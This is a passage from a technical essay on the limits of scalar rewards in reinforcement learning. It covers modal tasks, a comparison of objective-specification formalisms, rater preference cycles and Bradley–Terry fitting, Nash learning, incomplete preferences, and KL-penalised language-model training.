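Maximizing the average reward per step over an endless run also takes the distant future into account. As the table shows, this measure gives exactly the same ranking for "never leave" as logic does. A rover that eventually drives off the plateau spends only a finite time there and an endless time below, so its average reward is 0.

For the same reason, the long-run average ignores anything that happens only at the beginning. Suppose a rover can take two routes to a radio mast, where it then stays forever. One route crosses a field of scientific instruments, and the careful route avoids it. Both routes have the same long-run average reward, whatever the reward for crushing the instruments. A discounted reward can separate them by giving 1 for choosing the careful route, and so can the logical formula "eventually on the careful route".

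The undiscounted total that Bowling and colleagues use to cover average reward does distinguish the routes, because the careful rover has accumulated more reward at every horizon.

### Keeping a way back

"Always be able to get back to base" requires the rover to keep a return possible, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the distinction philosophers draw between what is true and what could or must be true. For example, "nothing can travel faster than light" is a stronger claim than "nothing travels faster than light", which only describes what happens. LTL can't express such tasks because its formulas describe only the run that actually occurs. Computation tree logic, whose formulas describe the branching futures open from each state, can express many modal statements.

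A modal reward, unlike an ordinary one, also depends on the transition function, which gives the probability of reaching each state after each action. For example, it could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot reach the base.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in any one environment, every modal reward has an ordinary reward that ranks policies the same way, because fixing the transition function makes the modal reward depend only on the state and action. They also prove that no single ordinary reward matches the modal reward's ranking in every environment, unless the modal reward is vacuous. This second result is true by definition, since they define "vacuous" to mean that such a single reward exists. Its importance depends on whether the tasks people care about are vacuous.

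The rover's task isn't. Suppose there are two plateaus, each with a base and a gully. The rover can stay at the base or drive into the gully, where it can wait or try to climb out. Climbing works on the northern plateau but never on the southern one. The operators object only to the rover being somewhere it can't get back from.

On the northern plateau, driving into the gully and waiting there forever is as good as staying at the base, but on the southern plateau it is worse. Each of these runs goes through the same states and actions on both plateaus, so any ordinary reward gives it the same return on both. A reward that gives the two runs equal returns in the north must therefore also give them equal returns in the south.

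This argument also applies to LTL formulas, reward machines and utilities of whole runs, because they all give identical runs identical scores. Keeping a record of the past therefore doesn't help. The task needn't violate any vNM axiom on either plateau, but it conflicts with Bowling and colleagues' assumption that a goal is a preference over histories, regardless of the world they occur in.

### Does this defeat the purpose of reinforcement learning?

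Skalse and Abate don't think it's enough for a reward to exist for each known environment. To write such a reward for the rover, the designer would have to list every state from which the base is reachable. They call this "very much against the spirit of RL", because much of the point of RL is to specify a task that an agent can pursue in an environment nobody has mapped.

They also give reasons to want modal instructions. If a simulator underestimates how slippery the slopes are, a rover trained to avoid unsafe places may still drive too close to them. A rover trained to avoid places from which it could quickly reach an unsafe place has a margin for error. Research on avoiding side effects often concerns what an agent can still undo or achieve later, which is also natural to express in modal terms.

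A critic could answer that the agent can learn what is possible while it learns the task. Skalse and Abate themselves sketch such a method. The agent also learns to estimate, for each state, how well it would do if it pursued only a side task from there, such as "return to base". The side task has its own reward and discount, and the reward for the main task depends on the estimate. Their example multiplies the main reward by tanh(V), where V is the value of the side task in the next state, and tanh(V) rises from 0 towards 1 as V grows from 0. If the base is unreachable, V is 0 and the agent gets no reward.

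Suppose the side task gives 1 for every step that ends at the base, with a discount of 0.99, and the rover can stay at the base once it arrives. From ten steps away, V is about 91 and the multiplier is almost 1. From 500 steps away, V is about 0.66 and the multiplier is only 0.58, although the way back is just as certain. This is why Skalse and Abate recommend a discount very close to 1. For avoiding places near danger, they suggest a low discount, such as 0.7, and subtracting V from the main reward. If entering an unsafe state ends the run, V is 1 for a state one step from danger but only 0.04 for a state ten steps away.

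The agent has to learn the side task with a method such as Q-learning, which can estimate the value of the best behaviour while the agent behaves differently. Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge in small environments, but they didn't prove this or test the method. They also warn that an agent concentrating on its main reward might not gather the experience it needs to judge whether it could return.

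Another possible answer is to test the ability directly. The operators could recall the rover at random moments during training and penalize it if it isn't back within a set time. If the state records the recall, this is an ordinary Markov reward, and the operators don't need a map. A rover that may be recalled at any time has a reason to stay out of the southern gully but not the northern one. The recalls change the task, however, since a rover that could return but ignores the signal is now penalized. They also suit only abilities that are safe to test, which rules out the ability to reach a cliff quickly, because the test could destroy the rover.

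These answers weaken the claim that reinforcement learning can't handle modal tasks, but the theorem still holds. The designer has to either let the reward depend on what the agent learns about the environment or add something to the environment, but doesn't have to map it.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways to specify an objective, including Markov rewards, average reward, LTL and reward machines, by which rankings of memoryless policies (including random ones) each can produce in a given environment. One method is at least as expressive as another if it can produce all the other's rankings in every finite environment. A single ranking in a single environment that only the other method can produce is enough to disprove this. The paper settles all 289 ordered pairs, including the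 trivial comparisons of each method with itself.

Applying an arbitrary function to a single discounted return is as expressive as assigning an arbitrary utility to every run, because rewards and a discount can be chosen to give every run a different return. For example, if an environment has ten possible transitions with rewards 0 to 9 and γ = 0.01, a run that starts with transitions 3, 7, 4 and 2 has a return of 3.070402…, and the digits identify every transition. The function can then assign any utility to that return. The paper acknowledges that this requires unlimited precision and functions that may be wildly irregular, so the result has little bearing on practice.

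Functions of the whole lottery over runs, of the discounted visit counts, and of several expected returns are also equally expressive. A reward that gives 1 for one transition and 0 for all others has an expected return equal to that transition's discounted visit count, so one such reward per transition recovers all the counts. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions could require 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 rewards. A third group of methods, equally expressive with one another, ranks these objects directly instead of assigning them numbers, which also allows lexicographic orders.

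The better-known methods differ in which rankings they cannot express. A regularized objective adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, such as the bonus for spreading out choices. Both regularized objectives and reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. The table lists rankings from the paper's proofs, some adapted to the examples here.

| Preference | Methods that can express it | Methods that can't |
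|---|---|---|
| Never leave; any chance of leaving at each step is as bad as leaving at once | Logic, average reward | Markov rewards, reward machines |
| Take the careful route when both routes end in the same place | Logic, Markov rewards, reward machines, regularized objectives | Average reward |
| Always do A, rather than always B, rather than always C | Markov rewards, reward machines, regularized objectives, average reward | Logic |
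| Leave exactly one of two doors open | Logic, reward machines | Markov rewards, regularized objectives |
| Choose either of two options for certain, rather than toss a coin | Regularized objectives | Logic, Markov rewards, reward machines, average reward |
| Care how the rover leaves base only if it keeps coming back | Average reward | Markov rewards, regularized objectives |

Logic fails in the third row because a formula is either true or false, so when nothing is random, it can sort policies into only two classes.

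Applying a function to the expected return makes some of these demands expressible, but not all. For the two doors, let opening the front door and shutting the back door each earn 1, and let the opposite actions each earn −1. With γ = 0.9, the wanted policies have returns of 10 and −10, while the unwanted ones have 0.53 and −0.53. Taking the absolute value ranks both wanted policies above the unwanted ones. The same approach can express "succeed at least half the time, and beyond that I don't care", which no utility function over runs can represent.

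The paper suggests that none of the most expressive methods is tractable to optimize in general, but leaves the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to future work. This is plausible because if an objective can assign any number to any policy, the other policies may give no clue to which of 10¹⁰⁰ is best, and an agent could find it only by trying them all. Restricting such objectives can make them manageable, as Zahavy and colleagues showed for convex functions of visit counts. The paper recommends knowing several methods and choosing one to suit the task.

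These results are limited because the paper holds the discount fixed and ranks only memoryless policies. Its impossibility results still hold when policies can use memory, but some of its other results don't. Two policies with memory can have identical visit counts but do things in a different order, so a reward machine can distinguish some policies that a function of visit counts can't.

The paper also considers whether anyone needs the most expressive methods. By the vNM theorem, someone who accepts independence and continuity may gain little from methods more expressive than utilities of runs, at least when only finitely many runs are possible. Such utilities can already express any objective that logic, reward machines or average reward can.

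Modal tasks are difficult because a single objective has to work across environments. The comparison misses this difficulty because it lets the designer write a new objective for each environment, and in that case a Markov reward can express everything a modal reward can. The rover's operators need one instruction that works on both plateaus, and they need it before they know which gully has a way out.

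## Preferences that run in circles or leave options unranked

Someone who wants the rover to be able to return can still compare any two of its policies once the environment is known. Other preferences may run in a circle, which breaks transitivity, or leave some pairs unranked, which breaks completeness.

A careful person seldom has circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But a group can have them even if each member's preferences are consistent, and developers train language models on the judgements of many people.

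### Three raters and three answers

Suppose three raters rank three answers to the same question:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore beats the next by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

No scalar reward r agrees with all three majorities. The differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would all have to be positive, but they always sum to zero. Adding memory to the state doesn't help, because the raters are already comparing complete answers.

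Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. If there are no cycles, moving repeatedly from any answer to one that beats it must end at an answer that beats all the others. That answer gets the highest reward, and repeating the process on the remaining answers ranks the rest. Liu and colleagues also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three answers is enough to rule out cycles.

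There is reason to doubt that a reward should match the group's majority preferences. An agent that paid a cent for every swap the majority favours would go from C to B to A and back to C, and be three cents poorer. Majority votes also don't reflect how much each rater cares. Ranking options by a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, the form Harsanyi's theorem requires, never produces a cycle. But the usual data record only which answer each rater chose, not how strongly they preferred it.

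### What the Bradley–Terry model does with a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn such choices into a reward. It treats the difference between two rewards as the strength of the preference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference in reward between A and B is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of ln 2, about 0.693, gives two thirds. In the cycle, each step has log-odds of 0.693, so the three steps add up to 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle must add up to 0.

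Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that minimize the average loss, where the loss on each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If an answer beats another two times in three and its reward exceeds the other's by d, the average loss for that pair is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + d/3. Around the loop, the three values of d sum to zero, so the d/3 terms cancel. The other term is convex, so its average is lowest when the three values are equal. Equal values that sum to zero must all be zero, so all three answers get the same reward.

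The model then predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). Predicting two thirds would give a loss of 0.637, so using a scalar raises the loss by about 0.057 nats. Three answers that split the raters evenly would also get equal rewards, so nobody could tell from the rewards alone that C beats A.

### When every majority is right

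The model can fail even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers raters who notice some differences more easily than others. For example, they spot an incoherent answer more easily than a subtle error in a fluent one. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in value multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a default tendency, such as choosing the more familiar format.

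Xing proves that Bradley–Terry rewards fit such choices exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the rewards are just rescaled true values. If attention varies, the sums are generally not zero. Suppose A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer |
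|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but the fitted reward ranks B above A. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model orders answers by their average win rate, which is 60% for A and 64% for B. B's average is higher because raters prefer it to C by a wide margin.

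Collecting more votes of the same kind won't fix this. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, so an even split may mean that two answers are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. Even when attention is known, telling which of two answers is better takes a number of votes that grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples the votes needed. The paper's main theorem extends this limit to choosing among many possible reward functions, even if the learner picks the questions as it goes.

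Xing also estimates the loss from using a scalar reward when preferences are weak. The loss is about one eighth of the average squared log-odds that remain after subtracting the best-fitting reward differences. For the three raters' cycle, this gives 0.693²/8 = 0.060 nats, close to the exact 0.057.

One remedy is to record how long raters take. Across 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their response times carried information about the size of the difference, while their choices carried almost none. Sensitivity also varied sixfold from person to person. This was a test of perception, so it is only indirect evidence about people who compare answers.

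### Detail that brings cycles to light

Reward models for language models turn each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compute the reward from it, so two answers with the same representation must get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from giving the same representation to answers that raters tell apart, and the other comes from inconsistencies among the comparisons that remain.

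They use the same two-to-one cycle as an example. If a coarse representation merges A and C, B wins half its comparisons with the merged answers, because it loses to A two times in three and beats C two times in three. The cycle disappears, and the whole loss of 0.057 nats comes from merging. If a richer representation separates the three answers, the whole loss comes from the cycle instead.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

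avoidable loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P

Here e is the average squared error in the win probabilities caused by merging. P is the probability that three random answers form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided vote. The factor ℓ is ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). If each richer representation keeps all the distinctions of the previous one, e never rises and a lower bound on P never falls. Dong and colleagues conclude that a representation can be too rich as well as too poor.

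The split is informative, but this conclusion needs a qualification. In the example, both representations have the same total loss. If a richer representation contains everything in the coarser one, the reward can ignore the additions, so the lowest achievable loss on complete data can't rise. Any increase must come from imperfect fitting, limited data or the theorem's limit on the size of reward differences.

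In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose as representations grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. Dong and colleagues also prove that training the representation and the reward together doesn't guarantee a good balance between the two parts of the loss.

### A policy that no rival beats

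Another approach is to learn the probability that raters prefer one answer to another, instead of a scalar reward. The designer then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced this approach for language models. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy.

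For the three raters, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, this policy ties when it answers A, wins a third of the votes when it answers B and wins two thirds when it answers C. It therefore averages half the votes, and the same is true against a rival that always answers B or C. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes, the Nash policy is guaranteed at least half the votes on average against any other model that gives a single answer. The even mixture is also optimal under the equal Bradley–Terry rewards, but so is always answering A, which loses two thirds of the votes to always answering C.

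Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy always gives the same answer if one answer beats every other, and otherwise mixes at least three answers. A cycle therefore doesn't always lead to a mixture. If a fourth answer D beats A, B and C, the policy always answers D, despite the cycle among the other three.

This method finds a policy without ranking all policies. The even mixture ties with both "always A" and "always B", even though A beats B. If training falls short of the equilibrium, the designer therefore has no overall ranking for judging the resulting policy.

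Scalar rewards can still help calculate the equilibrium. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that scores each answer by its chance of beating the current policy, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the current policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the scores are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.54. The policy shifts towards C, which beats A, and as C becomes more common, B's score rises. Over many rounds, the average policy approaches the equilibrium. The scores change with the policy and, like the quarry's changing penalty for dust, can produce a result that no fixed reward does.

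Hosseini and colleagues applied this idea without retraining the language model. They drew 64 answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs and computed an equilibrium among them. Another language model judged the results against reference answers. The expected win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.5% for summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% for general helpfulness and from 23.9% to 48.8% for following instructions. These figures compare selected answers with unselected ones, so they don't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from dropping the scalar reward. The method needs 2,016 comparisons for 64 answers, while a reward model needs only 64 scores.

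*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a more direct comparison from the original experiments on Nash learning. A model trained with Nash learning to summarize text had a win rate of 59.8% against the same model trained on a fitted reward.

### Answers on a clock face

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents a general preference model that avoids most of the computation of pairwise comparison by giving each answer several numbers instead of one. The simplest version in effect places answers on a clock face. It replaces the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula with the sine of the clockwise angle from one answer to another, times a scale factor. If A is at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with about two thirds of the votes when the scale factor is 0.8.

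But no position on this clock beats all three, because an answer beats only those less than half a turn clockwise from it, and three evenly spaced answers never fit within half a turn. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that adding more clocks helps, but that for any fixed number of clocks there is a cycle for which no answer can beat every member. They solve this by adding an ordinary reward to the clock's score, so that an answer with a high enough reward beats all others, whatever its position.

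RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick out good answers from a few candidates. Built on a small language model, the combined model scored 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the better of two general preference models. On a larger language model, the scores were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. These gains are small, and they may reflect a more flexible fit rather than real cycles in the preferences, because a scalar reward can also express which answer is best.

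Other methods also do without a single reward. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) stores the comparisons as a weighted graph, which can contain loops. With any of these methods, what the model has learned about people may still be wrong. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that training can systematically favour answers that a learned preference model overvalues.

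### How common cycles are

If cycles are rare or slight, a scalar reward loses little. Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing raters among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% produced a cycle. They also proved that if at least three raters each rank the answers at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. In their model, some answers can be more popular than others, but only up to a fixed factor. Real answers can range from correct to nonsensical, so the theorem is weak evidence of how often cycles occur in practice.

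Several experiments on cyclic preferences use artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built its test sets by switching criteria within each cycle, for example ranking A above B for honesty and B above C for helpfulness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge for language models. But it treated measures such as accuracy and running time as the voters, and it counted a subject as cyclic if any three measures produced even one cycle among any three models.

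Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from anonymous models, bears more directly on the question. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 language models. The part of the log-odds that no scalar could fit made up 4.2% of the total by squared size. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. No single scale of quality therefore fully explains these votes, but the misfit is tiny. After correction for noise, it adds about 0.0009 nats of loss per comparison, roughly a sixtieth of what the three raters' cycle adds.

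Even this figure doesn't necessarily mean that any majority preferences form a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive, as in Xing's example with A, B and C. No individual triple of models stood out in the Arena data, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The data also pool votes across many prompts, so they don't show how often cycles occur among answers to one question. On present evidence, cycles limit what a reward can represent, but nobody has shown that they are a large practical problem.

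### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose a woman has job offers in Oslo and Lisbon and, after much thought, has no preference between them. She might consider them equally good, or she might be unable to rank them. A small improvement to one offer can show which. Suppose the Oslo employer adds $100 to the yearly salary, and she prefers the new Oslo offer to the old one but still has no preference between Oslo and Lisbon. If she had considered the original offers equally good, she would now prefer Oslo, so she must have been unable to rank them.

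No assignment of numbers fits her preferences. If u(Oslo) = u(Lisbon), any increase in u(Oslo) makes Oslo the better job. If the numbers differ, one job was already better.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues use such cases to argue that a reward can't encode every goal. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass. There may be no common scale for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. Chang has also argued that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

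Abel and colleagues distinguish values that nobody can compare from values that have no common unit. A reward function can represent neither. The woman with two job offers could not rank them, which violates completeness. The town council with the dam had no rate of exchange between power and safety, which violates continuity.

The economist Robert Aumann questioned completeness in 1962, partly because it requires so much of the person who holds the preferences. He showed that much of expected utility theory holds without it. Under suitable conditions, there is still a utility function that gives a higher number to whichever option the person prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference.

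Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found an exact representation in 2004. If a preference satisfies transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that A is at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility. For the two jobs, the set might contain one function for career and one for family life:

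| Offer | Career | Family life | Equal weights | 60% weight on career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Oslo with the raise | 6.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Lisbon | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Both functions favour the raise, but they disagree about Oslo and Lisbon with or without it.

### A reward that ranks everything anyway

The last two columns of the table suggest that a scalar reward could agree with every preference the woman has. Any weighted sum with positive weights ranks the raise correctly, and she has no other preference it could contradict. If each utility comes from a Markov reward with the same discount, the weighted sum does too. Alice's partial orders on policies already require only this kind of agreement, since a reward may order the pairs she left unranked in any way.

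A complete ranking also protects against a kind of mistake. An agent that chose arbitrarily between unranked options could swap the Oslo job with the raise for Lisbon, then swap Lisbon for Oslo without the raise. Neither swap is for something worse, but together they lose the raise. An agent that maximizes a fixed reward never does this. (An agent without a complete ranking could avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but it would need to remember those options.)

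This reply loses the distinction between a preference and the lack of one. With 60% of the weight on career, an agent acting for the woman would turn down Lisbon, even if the Lisbon offer improved by 0.3 on both scales, since its score would then be only 5.1. She never endorsed that ranking, and a weight of 40% would reverse it while respecting her stated preferences just as well. The weight comes from the designer or from accidents in the data, and the finished reward doesn't show which rankings were hers and which came from the weight.

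Data from raters can produce the same result without anyone choosing a weight. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the Oslo job with the raise to the one without it, but they split evenly between Lisbon and either Oslo offer. The log-odds around this loop don't sum to zero, so no Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit places Lisbon between the two Oslo offers and predicts that 64% of raters would choose Oslo with the raise over Lisbon. Adding the $100 raise to the Oslo offer would therefore switch the choice of an agent trained on that reward from Lisbon to Oslo.

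### Optimal policies without a reward

An agent may not need a reward to have a best policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) starts from a preference over lotteries of trajectories. In this setting, runs have a fixed number of steps, and policies may use the whole history. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, it is at least as good as any other policy.

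They prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the preference is complete, transitive and "consistent". Consistency is half of the independence axiom. If B is at least as good as A, then mixing B with any C must be at least as good as mixing A with C in the same proportions. Independence also requires the converse, that if the mixture with B is at least as good as the mixture with A, then B is at least as good as A.

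The proof works backwards from the last step. At each history, the agent picks the action that leads to the best lottery, given the actions already chosen for later steps. Completeness and transitivity ensure that one of the finitely many actions is best, and consistency ensures that improving one branch never makes the whole plan worse. This is dynamic programming with comparisons instead of numbers, and the usual equations for optimal reward follow as a special case.

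The dam council's strict priorities meet these conditions, although no reward expresses them. A cruder rule also meets them. It ranks every safe plan above any plan with a risk of failure, ranks safe plans by how much power they produce, and ranks risky plans only by the size of the risk. Two safe plans that produce different amounts of power therefore tie once each is mixed with the same 1% chance of failure, which violates independence but not consistency.

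Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a preference that favours avoiding an action when judged from the start of a run but favours taking it after a particular first step. No policy is best at both points, so none is optimal in their sense.

The theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't extend to circular or incomplete ones. In the three raters' cycle, every answer loses to another. With the two jobs, neither offer is at least as good as the other, so nothing is optimal in the required sense. A weaker aim is to choose an option that no available alternative beats. Both Oslo and Lisbon meet that standard, and an agent that keeps the career and family scores separate can recognize that they rank the offers differently and ask the woman to decide.

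## Language models, where the state holds the whole text

The three raters compared finished answers, but a language model writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the writing process as an MDP:

- The state is the user's prompt together with every token written so far.
- The action is the next token.
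- The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the transition involves no chance.
- The reward is 0 for every token except the special one that ends the answer, which earns the score of the whole answer. There is no discount.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that after "the quick brown", the latest token alone, "brown", doesn't contain enough of the history to be a Markov state.

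Because the state holds the whole text, any score of a finished answer is a Markov reward. Suppose a publisher accepts British or American spelling but not a mixture. If the state were only the current word, this rule would pose the same problem as the "always move in the same direction" task. But when a language model chooses between "colour" and "color", its state shows whether it wrote "centre" or "center" earlier, so a score of 1 for consistent answers and 0 for mixed ones works as a Markov reward.

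If a preference between lotteries over finished answers obeys the vNM axioms, its utility function is a reward of this kind. The same result was of little use for robots, because every history needed its own number. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, so nobody could list all their scores either, but a program or another language model can compute each score when it's needed. Preferences that violate the axioms, such as strict priorities over risks, still have no reward that ranks all lotteries correctly.

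### Where the scores come from

For open-ended requests, developers often fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this a standard method for improving reasoning. Where no program can check the answer, developers can use a rubric. In the health experiments by Lan and colleagues, another language model judged whether an answer met each criterion.

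Many training methods have the model write several answers to the same prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25. In the simplest versions, every token in an answer gets the same number, even if the model spent hours using tools to produce it.

Han and Hu show that adding a constant to every answer's score can change how a model trains, even though the new scores express exactly the same preference. Each run receives the constant exactly once, unlike the delivery robot's bonus, which longer runs collected more of. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, so developers reweight the answers to correct for this. A discrepancy of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor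 of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens, so developers cap the weights. With capped weights, a constant added to every score can change the average update. Han and Hu derive a correction that removes this effect.

### A penalty for drifting from a reference model

Developers often begin with a copy of an existing model, called the reference model, and penalize the copy for drifting away from it. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) the reference model's probability. Training then maximizes the average, over the trained model's own answers, of

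r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

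The best policy under this objective has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Since that divergence is zero only when π = π*, the objective has exactly one maximum.

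The formula also shows that any policy π that gives positive probability to the same texts as the reference model is the only optimal policy for some reward. One such reward is r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Then exp(r(y)/β) = π(y)/π_ref(y), so the best policy is π itself. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to rewards for single tokens.

For example, suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often and the designer wants A 90% of the time. With β = 1, the rewards are ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61 for B, a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Without the penalty, the best policy for the same rewards is to give A every time, because raising A's probability always raises the expected reward.

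The penalty, like the bonus for spreading out choices, can make the even mixture the only optimal policy in rock, paper, scissors. This happens, for example, if the reference model plays that mixture and all three moves have the same reward.

None of this contradicts the earlier impossibility proofs. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the penalized reward contains the policy's own probabilities, so it isn't a fixed score of the text. Like that bonus, the penalty violates independence if the axiom applies to the agent's own choices. Korbak and colleagues prefer to describe this training as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

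The penalty can make almost any policy optimal, but the choice of best policy also fixes how the others rank, because their order depends only on their KL divergence from the best one, as derived above. If the best policy gives A 90% of the time and B otherwise, always giving A has a divergence of 0.11 and a coin toss has 0.51, so always giving A ranks higher. A designer who would rather have the coin toss than never get B can't express this ranking with any choice of reward, β and reference model that keeps the 90% policy optimal.

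### The same reward with another reference model

The reward β ln(π/π_ref) is defined in terms of the desired policy π, so the designer can write it only by already knowing how likely every answer should be. Likewise, the recipe in the first section required knowing the right action in every state.

*Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, substitutes β ln(π/π_ref) for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to people's comparisons. The term with Z cancels because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. The comparisons provide the information about what people want, so the designer never has to write the reward.

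A reward that produces the right policy with one reference model may not do so with another. The table shows how often the trained model gives A when A's reward exceeds B's by ln 9.

| Reference model's share of A | β | Trained model's share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 98.8% |
| Any | No penalty | 100% |

A developer who reuses the same reward with a newer reference model may therefore get a different mixture of answers.

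Values of β ln(π/π_ref) are also hard to interpret on their own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show how the choice of reference model can make these implicit rewards fall during training. Their average over the reference model's own answers is 0 when training starts and negative once the two models differ, so a fall in this average doesn't mean the model's answers are getting worse.

### Fewer kinds of answer

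Some developers leave out the penalty because they consider it too restrictive for long chains of reasoning. Without it, if one answer has the highest score, the best policy is to give that answer every time. With pass/fail scores, every mixture of correct answers is optimal, so the learning process determines which one the model ends up with.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this process in a simplified learner that has one adjustable number for each answer. Suppose it gives the correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong answer otherwise. A and B each score 1, which is 0.4 above the average of 0.6. The learner multiplies this difference by each answer's probability, so A's number rises at a rate of 0.16 and B's at 0.08. A therefore pulls ahead, although both answers are equally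 good. This collapse depends on the learner sometimes giving wrong answers, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable. If every answer were correct, none would score above average and the mixture wouldn't change.

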